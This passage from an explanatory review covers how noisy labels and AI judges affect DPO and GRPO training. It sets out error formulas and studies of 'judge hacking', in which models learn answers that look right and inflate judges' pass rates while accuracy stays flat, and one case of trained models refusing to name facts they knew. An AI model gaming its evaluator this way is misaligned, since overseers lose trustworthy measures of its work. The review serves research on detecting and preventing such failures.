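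The margin formula is also a derivation, and it requires more assumptions than the first. The model must be trained on the same pair repeatedly, with an independent chance of error each time, until the average push is zero. The gold labels must also favour the same answer every time. If people would choose the better answer only 80% of the time, a judge that flips 10% of their choices will choose it 74% of the time, and the margin will settle at 1.05 instead of the 1.39 it would reach without the flips.

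In practice, a judge usually labels each pair once, and training reuses that label. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that DPO keeps raising the margin in the labelled direction when the label is fixed. With enough training, a model may therefore memorise a wrong label instead of averaging it with correct ones. The formula fits better when many pairs are so alike that the model can't learn their labels separately.

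Huang and colleagues also give an example in which a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model's own implicit score was 5.5 points higher for the correct answer. DPO gives a label more weight the more strongly it contradicts the implicit score, so wrong labels get the most weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by the widest margins. In this example, the weight would be 0.996, close to the maximum of 1.

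If the developer knows the error rate, a different loss can undo the average effect of the errors. Chowdhury and colleagues use

$$\hat{\mathcal L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $\mathcal L(y_w,y_l)$ is the DPO loss for the pair as labelled and $\mathcal L(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss with the two answers swapped. Averaged over random flips, this equals the DPO loss on clean labels. They tested it by training GPT-2 Large, an older and small language model, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs. A sentiment classifier supplied the gold labels, and the researchers flipped 40% of them. On clean labels, ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.99. On the flipped labels it scored 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 1,000, while the corrected loss stayed at 0.99 throughout. Even at 40% errors,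 the labels still contained enough information to learn the task almost perfectly. But it was an easy task, and the flips were independent by construction.

### Error rates that differ between answers

Some judges accept or reject single answers instead of comparing two, and may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If $\rho_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $\rho_1$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects, the factor 1 − 2ε becomes $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$. For the judge in the earlier example, which accepted 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the factor is 1 − 0.4 − 0.1, so half of the training signal remains. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports mathematics experiments with rates of 0.1 and 0.2, which leave 70% of the signal. Correcting the rewards for these known rates brought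 the trained models' results close to those obtained with clean rewards.

A low average error rate can hide a serious problem when the error rate differs from pair to pair. In an invented example, a judge mislabels 5% of ordinary pairs but 60% of pairs in which the worse answer is much longer. If the second kind makes up 15% of the data, the overall error rate is about 13%, which looks harmless. By the margin formula, however, the model settles at a margin of 2.9 in favour of the better answer on ordinary pairs and −0.4 on the others, where it learns to prefer the long, worse answer. More data from the same judge would only make this outcome more certain.

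*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped. The loss ignores a pair when the estimate is 50% and reverses the label when it is higher. This would correct the imaginary judge's errors if the estimates were right, but a model that estimates these probabilities for its own labels might well miss the same pairs it misjudges. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) likewise warns that AI-produced labels can introduce systematic biases as well as random noise.

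### How errors add up across a batch

In a real model, every pair changes the same weights, so the two kinds of pair are not separate as they are in the example with long answers. Learning to prefer padding on some prompts can make the model pad its answers on others. Measuring the damage from wrong labels therefore requires adding up their effects over a whole batch.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, do this for majority-vote rewards, which treat a model's most frequent answer as correct. Their training method is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to the average for the same prompt. They compare the update from majority-vote rewards, $G_{\text{mv}}$, with the update that gold rewards would have produced from the same answers, $G_{\text{gold}}$:

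$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-b)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_{\perp}$$

- $b$ is the shrinkage, the part of the gold update that the majority-vote update fails to deliver.
- $E_{\perp}$ is the misdirection, a change at right angles to the gold update. It moves the weights in a direction that the gold labels don't call for.

Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so a developer can offset it with more steps or larger ones. Misdirection is worse, because a larger step enlarges it too. Its size relative to the gold update, $R_{\perp} = \lVert E_{\perp}\rVert / \lVert G_{\text{gold}}\rVert$, is given by

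$$R_{\perp}^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

- $B$ is the number of prompts in the batch, and ε is the share of prompts with a wrong label.
- $s_e$ is the typical size of the misdirection from one wrong label, and $s_g$ is the typical size of the gold update from one prompt.
- $\rho_e$ measures how far the errors on different prompts point in the same direction. It is zero if they have no direction in common and 1 if they are identical.
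- $\rho_g$ measures the same thing for the gold updates.

The formula follows from the way that arrows add. A hundred steps in random directions take a walker about ten steps from the start, since the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. A hundred steps in the same direction take the walker a hundred steps away. Gold updates share a direction, because much of what helps on one problem helps on others, so their sum eventually grows in proportion to the batch. Independent errors grow only with the square root, and a large enough batch leaves them far behind. Shared errors grow in proportion to the batch, just as the gold updates do, so the ratio stops falling at a floor of

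$$R_{\perp} \to \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

The table below shows the formula's results for 30% wrong labels, with $s_e = s_g$ and $\rho_g = 0.02$, which is close to one of the values Wilson and colleagues measured.

| Prompts in the batch | Misdirection, independent errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Misdirection, shared errors ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
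| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

With 16 prompts, the two kinds of error are almost impossible to tell apart. The floor is proportional to ε, so halving the shared errors halves the remaining damage. A low error rate therefore still helps, but it can't guarantee a good update by itself.

Wilson and colleagues find the same factor as before when rewards are flipped independently with probability ε, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{gold}}$. Random flipping changes an average reward of $r$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$, and subtracting the group's average removes the constant $\varepsilon$. The factor holds at every step, for whatever answers the model is currently writing, whereas in DPO it holds only on the first step because the weights change as the margins grow.

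### Random flips and shared flips

The researchers tested the theory on five open Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote 16 answers to each of at least several hundred mathematics problems. The researchers computed the gradient of each answer's log-probability, compressed it to 65,536 numbers and stored it. An update under any reward is a weighted sum of these gradients, so they could compare many rewards on the same answers.

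Even two gold updates differ if they come from different problems. When the researchers split the problems into halves, the cosine between the two halves' gold updates was between 0.37 and 0.84, depending on the model. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and a negative value an opposing direction.) The majority-vote update from one half was about as close in direction to the gold update from the other half as the two gold updates were to each other. After correcting for the noise from sampling a limited number of problems, the researchers estimated the cosine between the majority-vote and gold directions at between 1.00 and 1.01 on all five models. Sampling error can push these estimates slightly above 1.

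They then replaced the majority vote with gold labels that they had deliberately corrupted. In one version they flipped labels at random. In the other they flipped the same share by a common rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same correction for noise:

| Share of labels flipped | Cosine with the gold direction, random flips | Cosine with the gold direction, flips by length |
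|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When about 30% of the labels are wrong, the length rule turns the update slightly against the gold direction, even though there are more than twice as many correct labels as wrong ones. Random flips at the same rate leave the direction intact, although this estimate is too noisy for a confidence interval. The researchers found the same contrast on the other models.

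The update from an off-the-shelf reward model with 3 billion parameters had a cosine similarity of 0.982 with the gold update (interval 0.974 to 0.991), a small but measurable deviation of about 11 degrees. The reward model's errors were slightly more alike across prompts ($\rho_e$ of 0.054) than the length rule's (0.042 to 0.048), but its update was far closer to gold. Shared errors do little harm if they are small or lie mostly along the gold direction. So $\rho_e$ alone isn't enough to predict the damage, and finding a shared bias in a judge doesn't show that training on its labels will fail.

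Wilson and colleagues also show why a wrong label has so little effect on its own prompt. With 64 to 128 prompts in a batch, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a prompt came from that prompt's own gradient. In Qwen3-4B-Base's first batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer and at least one correct answer. The whole batch's update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these problems, according to a first-order estimate.

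The agreement with gold applies only to problems with both correct and wrong answers. If all the answers are wrong, the gold reward is the same for each and produces no update, but the majority vote may still reward some of them. In one batch, 92 of 256 problems gave no gold update. Including these problems hardly changed the expected direction, but it raised the misdirection within the batch from 0.43 to 0.75 times the size of the gold update.

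Mathematical answers also suit this method unusually well, because a program can match them and a model's mistakes on one problem may be largely unrelated to its mistakes on another. The experiment did not include a model prompted to judge its own advice or prose, where a bias toward long or agreeable answers could affect every prompt. The arithmetic of adding gradients also applies to DPO, but the measured values come from GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1, so they don't show how similar the errors would be in a self-rewarding loop.

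### Gold labels still end ahead

Wrong labels can lead to a different final model even when each update points in roughly the right direction. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with gold rewards and once with majority-vote rewards, using the same problems in the same order. After 20 steps, the majority-vote updates were still within 14 degrees of the gold direction. On the 500 test problems in MATH-500, the accuracy of a single answer had risen by 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 with gold rewards. But the accuracy of the most frequent answer among 64 had risen only from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, compared with 84.5% after gold training.

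Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap, although a larger batch should have helped if leftover independent errors were the cause. The researchers also found an average cosine of 0.03 between the errors from nine successive steps, compared with 0.40 for the gold updates and 0.001 for a random reward. The errors therefore tended slightly in the same direction and accumulated a little faster than a random walk. It is unclear whether this small effect explains the gap, and the runs were too short to show how it develops. Longer runs with majority-vote rewards can also collapse.

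Labels with similar accuracy had different effects on training depending on which model produced them. The researchers relabelled the model's answers at step 20 with the majority answers of the original, untrained model. These were correct on 33% of problems, compared with 35% for the current model's majority answers. Yet the original model's labels produced only 63% of the gold update, while the current model's labels produced 98%.

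Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that wrong labels do more harm than earlier studies had suggested. Those studies reported that models could learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the data were right. After removing them, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers alone. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 9% lower than with correct answers, and no better than with a reward only for putting an answer in the required format.

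This is consistent with the theory of independent errors, in which correct signals outweigh the errors only if they are the majority, because training only on wrong answers provides no correct signals. With 10% wrong answers, the loss was only 1.5%. With half the answers wrong, the loss was over 3%, and several algorithms designed to handle noise did no better than ordinary GRPO. One of these was a correction of the kind that had worked well on randomly flipped rewards.

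A likely reason is that each question kept the same wrong answer through three passes over the data, so it never got a correct label. The model had also produced the wrong answers itself, and could earn rewards by repeating them. Its average reward was 149% higher than on the clean data. A model that judges its own answers may face a similar problem if it returns to the same prompts.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors. They checked 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5–12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

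### Why win rates can fall sharply

An older experiment seems to show much greater sensitivity to noise in preference labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, report in their abstract that 10 percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. They used T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to write helpful replies in a dialogue. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. A reward model with 11 billion parameters supplied the gold labels. They then corrupted some of these labels, trained T5-Large with DPO, and measured how often the reward model preferred T5-Large's new answers to those it had written before training.

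The full results are less alarming than the abstract. Below 30% noise, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. The losses of 20–30 points appeared only when the noise was already above 40%. At 45%, the trained model still won more than half of the comparisons, and its win rate fell below half only when the labels were entirely random. Later papers sometimes omit this detail. *ROPO* (2024), for example, cites the drop of 30% for a 10% increase in noise without mentioning that it occurs only at high noise rates.

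On this reading, the results largely agree with the theory. At 45% errors, a tenth of the correct update remains, so some learning is still possible. At 50%, nothing useful remains, but random labels still move the weights. The steep fall near 50% is also expected when the amount of data is fixed. By the formula of Chowdhury and colleagues, a dataset with 30% errors is equivalent to a clean dataset about 16% of its size, one with 40% errors to about 4%, and one with 45% errors to only 1%. At low error rates, there may be more data than training needs, and a model that already wins most comparisons has little room to show a difference.

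Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, predict this pattern for training that stops after a limited number of steps, as it does in practice. For a simplified model of the data, they prove that randomly flipped labels barely affect accuracy at low noise if the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example are far apart. Close to 50% noise, accuracy falls roughly in a straight line. When the representations overlap, accuracy starts to fall at much lower noise unless there is more data.

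Im and Li tested the prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B to answer statements about two traits, a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make acausal trades (an idea from decision theory). The representations for the second trait were over three times as far apart, and accuracy on it withstood a higher noise rate. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model separated the examples less well and was less robust to noise. T5-Large, which is smaller and older still, may therefore have been especially sensitive to noise, though they did not test it. In newer work, *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that every method it compared, including several designed for noisy labels, still got worse as the researchers flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, and that plain DPO was highly sensitive.

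The two experiments also measured different things. Wilson and colleagues estimated the direction of an update after removing the effects of limited sampling, whereas Gao and colleagues measured what a model had learned from a finite set of pairs. An update can point in the right direction on average and still be too small or too noisy for the model to learn much from it.

Gao and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise matters and the type does not, which is nearly the opposite of what Wilson and colleagues found. They compared flipping labels at random, making mistakes more likely when the gold scores were close, and adding random numbers to the scores before comparing them. All three did similar harm at the same error rate. But all three draw each error independently, and none systematically favours long answers, flattering answers or any other kind, so the conclusion doesn't extend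 to errors that share a bias. Neither team trained a model with DPO on labels flipped by a common rule and then measured its win rate, which would be the most direct test of how a biased judge affects the model that learns from it.

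## When the judge rewards answers that look right

A model that judges its own answers without an answer key tends to repeatedly accept wrong answers that look right. It can judge an answer by solving the problem and comparing results, or by how the answer reads, for instance whether each step seems to follow from the last. An ordinary judging prompt doesn't force it to solve the problem. If it goes by how the answer reads, it will give similar scores to a correct answer and a well-written wrong one, and training on its labels will make both more common.

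In an example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a small model is asked how many pictures three people drew altogether if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly works out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored this answer 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

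Judges accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested eleven models as judges, and all of them accepted more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judges' errors were wrong answers they accepted, in 14 of 20 settings. These are shared errors, as described in the previous section, and a developer who has only the judge's scores can't see them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on noisy verifiers, argues that errors become systematic when there is no independent reference to expose them.

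### How far the pass rate can exceed the accuracy

Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy and $P$ its pass rate, the share of its answers that the judge accepts. The judge accepts a share TPR of the correct answers (the true-positive rate) and a share FPR of the wrong ones (the false-positive rate). Correct answers make up $a$ of the total and wrong answers $1-a$, so

$$P = a\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

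Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the amount by which the judge overrates the model:

$$P - a = (1-a)\cdot\text{FPR} - a\,(1-\text{TPR}) \;\le\; (1-a)\cdot\text{FPR} \;\le\; 1-a$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. The gap is largest, at $1-a$, when the judge accepts everything. This limit is almost trivial, since no pass rate can exceed 1, but it shows that overrating is a greater concern for weaker models. A judge can overrate a model that is right 95% of the time by at most 5 percentage points, but it can overrate one that is right 20% of the time by up to 80 points.

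In the main experiment on this failure, accuracy was 0.20, while the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 during training. The gap between pass rate and accuracy therefore grew from 0.52 to 0.74, out of a possible 0.80. Of every 100 answers, 80 were wrong, and the judge must have accepted at least 52 of these at the start and at least 74 at the end, giving false-positive rates of at least 65% and 92.5%.

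The starting figures also suggest why the pass rate rose. Suppose the judge accepts all 20 correct answers and 52 wrong ones, and rejects the remaining 28. If each preference pair joins an accepted answer with a rejected one, the rejected answer is always wrong, but the preferred answer is also wrong in roughly 72% of pairs, assuming all questions are equally hard. In those pairs, both answers would have the same gold label, so training on them can teach the model only what makes a wrong answer acceptable to the judge.

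### A self-judging loop with a hidden answer key

These numbers come from Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a single-author preprint from July 2026. Zhou used Qwen3 models, mainly the one with 4 billion parameters, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The model had to return its final answer and a short trace of its working in a fixed format, with its reasoning mode switched off. These restrictions made it much worse at the task than when it has room to reason, in which case it solves about 93% of the problems.

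In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and then scored them between 0 and 1 without seeing the correct answer. Answers that scored 0.5 or more were accepted. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. After each round, a program compared the model's answers to 1,319 separate test questions with the answer key. The model never saw this key, and training did not use it.

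The pass rate's rise from 0.72 to 0.94 was measured over three runs. As a control, Zhou repeated the loop with exact match to the answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and Zhou concludes that optimising against the judge, rather than DPO itself, inflated the pass rate. Flat accuracy is weak evidence of harm here, because even perfect labels barely improved the model in the control. The rising pass rate is stronger evidence, since a developer who relied on it would have thought the training was a great success.

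Larger models had the same problem. On a slightly easier set of 128 test questions, the results after training were:

| Parameters | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass rate after | Gap after | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| 4 billion | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.909 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
| 8 billion | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.951 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
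| 14 billion | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.922 | 0.531 | 0.609 |

The results were less consistent with another model family. Zhou ran the loop five times with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 while accuracy stayed about the same. In the other two, the pass rate did not rise. Whether the same setup fails can therefore depend on chance, so a single run without this failure is poor evidence that a judge is safe to train on.

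Much of the gap comes from the ban on reasoning. The same model reaches 93% accuracy with reasoning. At that accuracy, the judge would have few mistakes to accept, and the gap could be at most $1-a$, or 7 percentage points. Few developers would train a mathematics model with its reasoning switched off, so 0.74 does not predict the result of ordinary training.

But accuracy can also be low because the problems are hard. In an experiment without training, Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs for 120 recent coding problems, this time with reasoning, and checked them with hidden tests. The model also judged its own programs, and Zhou selected the one it rated highest for each problem. With one candidate per problem, the share of selected programs that the model judged correct was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. With 16 candidates, the gap was 59 points, while the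 share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Related results, and one that partly conflicts

Wang found much the same with judges that were separate from the writer and stayed fixed throughout training. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, learned GSM8K under various judges, in 12 combinations. The judge's acceptance rate on new problems rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it. Accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 on average. (Wang is also a sole author, and discloses that an AI model carried out the computations and drafted the paper.)

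With correct labels as the reward, the larger model gained 0.054 under the same recipe, so the judge does seem to have reduced its gain. The smaller model made no detectable gain even with correct labels, and weak judges made it worse. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02 while the judge came to accept almost everything the model wrote. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, acceptance rose only from 0.47 to 0.58 and accuracy held steady.

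A larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers than a smaller one from the same family, but size alone doesn't reliably predict how many a judge will accept. Late in training, the Qwen judge accepted 47% of the smaller model's wrong answers, another judge accepted 76%, and a judge from the OLMo family accepted 89%, though all three had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) seems at first to contradict all this. Yue and Vance trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The models had memorised particular wrong answers that the judge accepted, and those answers were of no use on other questions.

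The form of an answer did carry over to new questions. When Yue and Vance rewarded long answers, the models wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs. This may reconcile their results with Zhou's, because a one-line fact has little form to improve, whereas a worked solution has a structure and style that a model can reuse on any problem. No one has tested this explanation directly, and Yue and Vance also used a penalty, which Wang did not, to keep their models close to the starting point.

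### Why a panel of judges doesn't fix it

Zhou's results suggest that the model learned more than the quirks of one judge, because its wrong answers also got past judges that had played no part in the training. A Llama judge accepted 48% of the model's wrong answers before training and 57% afterwards, and a Gemma judge's rate rose from 76% to 92%. A Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 77% of the wrong answers that the training had taught the model to get past its own judge.

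Zhou calls this a blind spot that judge families share. Wang's results support a weaker version of the claim. A Llama judge was rarely more likely than usual to accept wrong answers that the smallest Qwen2.5 judge had accepted. For wrong answers that the two larger Qwen judges had accepted, the effect carried over only partly. Even in Zhou's data, the Llama judge's false-positive rate rose by only 9 points.

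Zhou's panel of three judges, drawn from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, accepted an answer only if all three agreed. In one run it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, while its strictest member alone would have accepted 57%. The panel's average over three runs was 65%. Correlated errors explain only part of this leniency. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would still have accepted 47%, because each judge accepts so many wrong answers on its own.

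Correlation between the judges' errors mattered more on code, where the judges started out stricter. Three judges unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

The panel did worse still as a training reward. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%. The model had learned to write answers that all three judges on the panel would accept, and the larger judge evidently accepted them too.

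The judges on a panel can also share the opposite error and reject correct answers. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, strict judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Only twelve such answers appeared among 750 training questions, and a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of them. The two models trained on the panel's verdicts then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

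### Making the judge commit to an answer

In Zhou's remedy, the judge must write down its own final answer, in a form that a program can read, before it may use the candidate answer. It accepts the candidate only if the two match. In a test on 128 questions with the candidate visible throughout, a judge told to work the problem out for itself and reject when uncertain still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to an answer first, it accepted 1.2%, or about one wrong answer. The rate was also about 1% in a test on all 1,319 questions that withheld the candidate until the judge had answered, so whether the judge could see the candidate beforehand mattered little.

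The improvement has a simple explanation. For a committed judge to accept a wrong answer, its own answer must be the same wrong answer, so the judge must have failed the problem. If it solves a share $s$ of the problems in question, and the candidate doesn't influence its answer, then

$$\text{FPR} \le 1-s \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad P-a \le (1-a)(1-s)$$

With $s$ at 0.93, the false-positive rate can't exceed 7%. At an accuracy of 0.20, this lowers the limit on the gap from 0.80 to 0.056. The actual false-positive rate is usually lower, because two wrong answers to a problem seldom agree by accident. The bound also works as a test of independence. If a judge could solve 93% of the problems but accepted 72% of the wrong answers, it can't have been solving them independently, and the answers it was shown must have influenced its verdicts.

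There is a rival account in which judging is always a matter of solving. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a judge without an answer key as a "latent solver", which in effect works out its own answer and checks whether the candidate agrees. If the judge solves a share $c$ of problems and each has $k$ possible answers, then

$$\text{TPR} = c, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{1-c}{k-1}$$

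On four-option questions, a judge that solves 70% would accept 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A judge that solves 25% would accept 25% of each, which is no better than guessing. These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. When the judge and the writer tend to make the same mistakes, the judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers. If it repeats the writer's mistakes as often as it gets problems right, it accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, and its verdicts can't distinguish between them.

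Zhou's results are evidence against the idea that judges solve problems by default. By Chen's formulas, a judge that solves 93% of problems with open-ended numerical answers should accept about 93% of correct answers and almost no wrong ones. After training, the difference between the two rates was only 0.06. Chen and colleagues treat their formulas as an upper bound, so the result doesn't refute them, but it shows that a judge may not use its ability to solve a problem when judging answers to it. Lin and colleagues had found an earlier sign of this. After controlling for whether the candidate answer was correct, a model's success on a question only weakly predicted whether it would judge someone else's answer to that question correctly. Giving each judge its own answer as a reference raised this correlation by 0.35 on average.

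Having the judge commit to its own answer also worked as a training reward. Zhou repeated the self-judging loop with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, whereas the usual judge's false-positive rate had risen from 65% to 89% on the same questions. The change kept wrong answers from inflating the score, but the model's accuracy in mathematics again stayed about the same.

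Part of the improvement may come from letting the judge reason at greater length. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that scored candidates could write at most 256 tokens, while the one that solved the problem first had reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048. Zhou's set-up also made the writer and the solving judge less likely to share mistakes than in ordinary self-judging, because only the judge could reason. A model that wrote and judged under the same conditions would be more likely to make the same mistake twice, and its committed answer as judge would then match the wrong answer it had written.

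### When the judge's own answer is wrong

The remedy uses the judge's own solution in place of an answer key, so that solution has to be good. In Zhou's coding experiment with 16 candidates, committing to a solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

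In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the method on short Python tasks with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote batches of programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. The highest-scoring programs seeded the next batch, and hidden tests checked which programs were correct. One task was to merge overlapping time intervals. In two runs of this task, with 96 programs each, 90 and 93 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The judge cited the faulty line, which merged intervals that don't touch, as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, no faulty program scored highly in either run.

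On a second task, reading durations from text, the number of faulty programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution to this task was wrong and passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks. In one run, the programs settled at exactly that pass rate while their score was 0.99.

As an easy precaution, Gozel proposes having the judge attempt the tasks beforehand and checking its answers against tests it has never seen. Claude Opus 4.8 failed all three attempts at the duration task, where committing backfired. But it solved the interval task only once in three attempts, and committing worked there both times. If its true success rate is one in three, it would solve that task twice in a row only one time in nine, so committing may have worked there partly by luck. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the interval task in all three attempts and was rarely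 fooled on it even without committing. The study is small, with four tasks and few repeats, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges.

Gozel examined 24 default judging set-ups from eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found none that made the judge commit to an answer before seeing the candidate's. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers under a similar instruction.

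Committing to an answer, like taking a majority vote, requires answers that a program can compare. Two good letters of condolence might not share a sentence, so a judge that accepted only letters like its own would reject most good ones. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a list of criteria or a set of tests, but leaves this to future work.

For tasks of this kind, Google DeepMind's alignment team proposes a different approach in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The team also starts from the observation that convincing a judge is often easier than doing the task well, and trains two models to argue against each other in front of the judge. The team reports that this can reduce reward hacking. A debate needs no matching answer, since an opponent only has to point out what is wrong. But the opponent has to notice the mistake first, and in *Debate Helps Weak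 Judges Reward Stronger Models* the critics' most common error was also to endorse a wrong answer.

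## What happens over repeated rounds of self-judging

In a self-rewarding loop, the model trained on one round's labels produces the labels for the next. The labels therefore get better each round if training improves the model's judgement, and worse if training degrades it, even if the method stays the same. Researchers have observed both outcomes, in some cases with the same training recipe.

### Early gains with Llama 2 70B

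The first results were favourable. Yuan and colleagues tested each version of their model on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They also measured how often the model, as judge, ranked two human-written answers in the same order as people had.

| Round | Training added | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with people |
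|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervised examples of answering and judging | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| 2 | DPO on labels from the round 1 model | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| 3 | DPO on labels from the round 2 model | 20.44% | 81.7% |

The judge improved by 3 percentage points over the second and third rounds, the only ones that used self-generated labels. It had already improved by 13.6 points, from 65.1%, when the researchers added supervised examples of judging that they had filtered using human rankings. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the later improvement came from better instruction following in general, since judging also involves following instructions. However, the test used a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't show whether the judge remained accurate on the model's own answers as they changed.

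The model's answers also grew much longer. Their average length on AlpacaEval rose from 1,092 characters in the first round to 1,552 in the second and 2,552 in the third, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the higher win rate. The researchers also preferred the later versions in their own blind comparison on 50 prompts. But the gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning, and some test scores fell. Between the first and third rounds, accuracy dropped from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school mathematics and from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of hard science questions. The researchers conclude that the training mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew.

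They also acknowledge that they had run three rounds with one model, had not tested its safety, and did not know whether it could learn to exploit its own judge. They expected the improvement to level off eventually.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports such a levelling off in a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To stop answers from growing longer, the researchers took the answers that scored close to the best and chose the shortest as the preferred one. The model's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the evaluator's preference for long answers, rose from 25.5% before the first round to 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% over four rounds. The last round added only 0.6 points.

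The researchers attribute the plateau to the judge, which the usual loop never trains directly. In their variant, the model also compares pairs of its own judgements, and DPO trains it to produce the kind it prefers. This version reached 39.4% and gained 4 points in the fourth round. It trained on judgements only in the first two rounds, so if better judging explains the fourth-round gain, the benefit was delayed.

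### Preferred and rejected answers grow alike

Another possible reason for a plateau is that a model's worst answers improve along with its best ones. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the usual loop for four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B and had an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score the answers in each pair. The gap in scores between the preferred and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar.

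DPO pushes the probabilities of the two answers in opposite directions, so if the answers are almost paraphrases of each other, most of the update cancels. Wang and colleagues express this as a bound on the difference between the two gradients:

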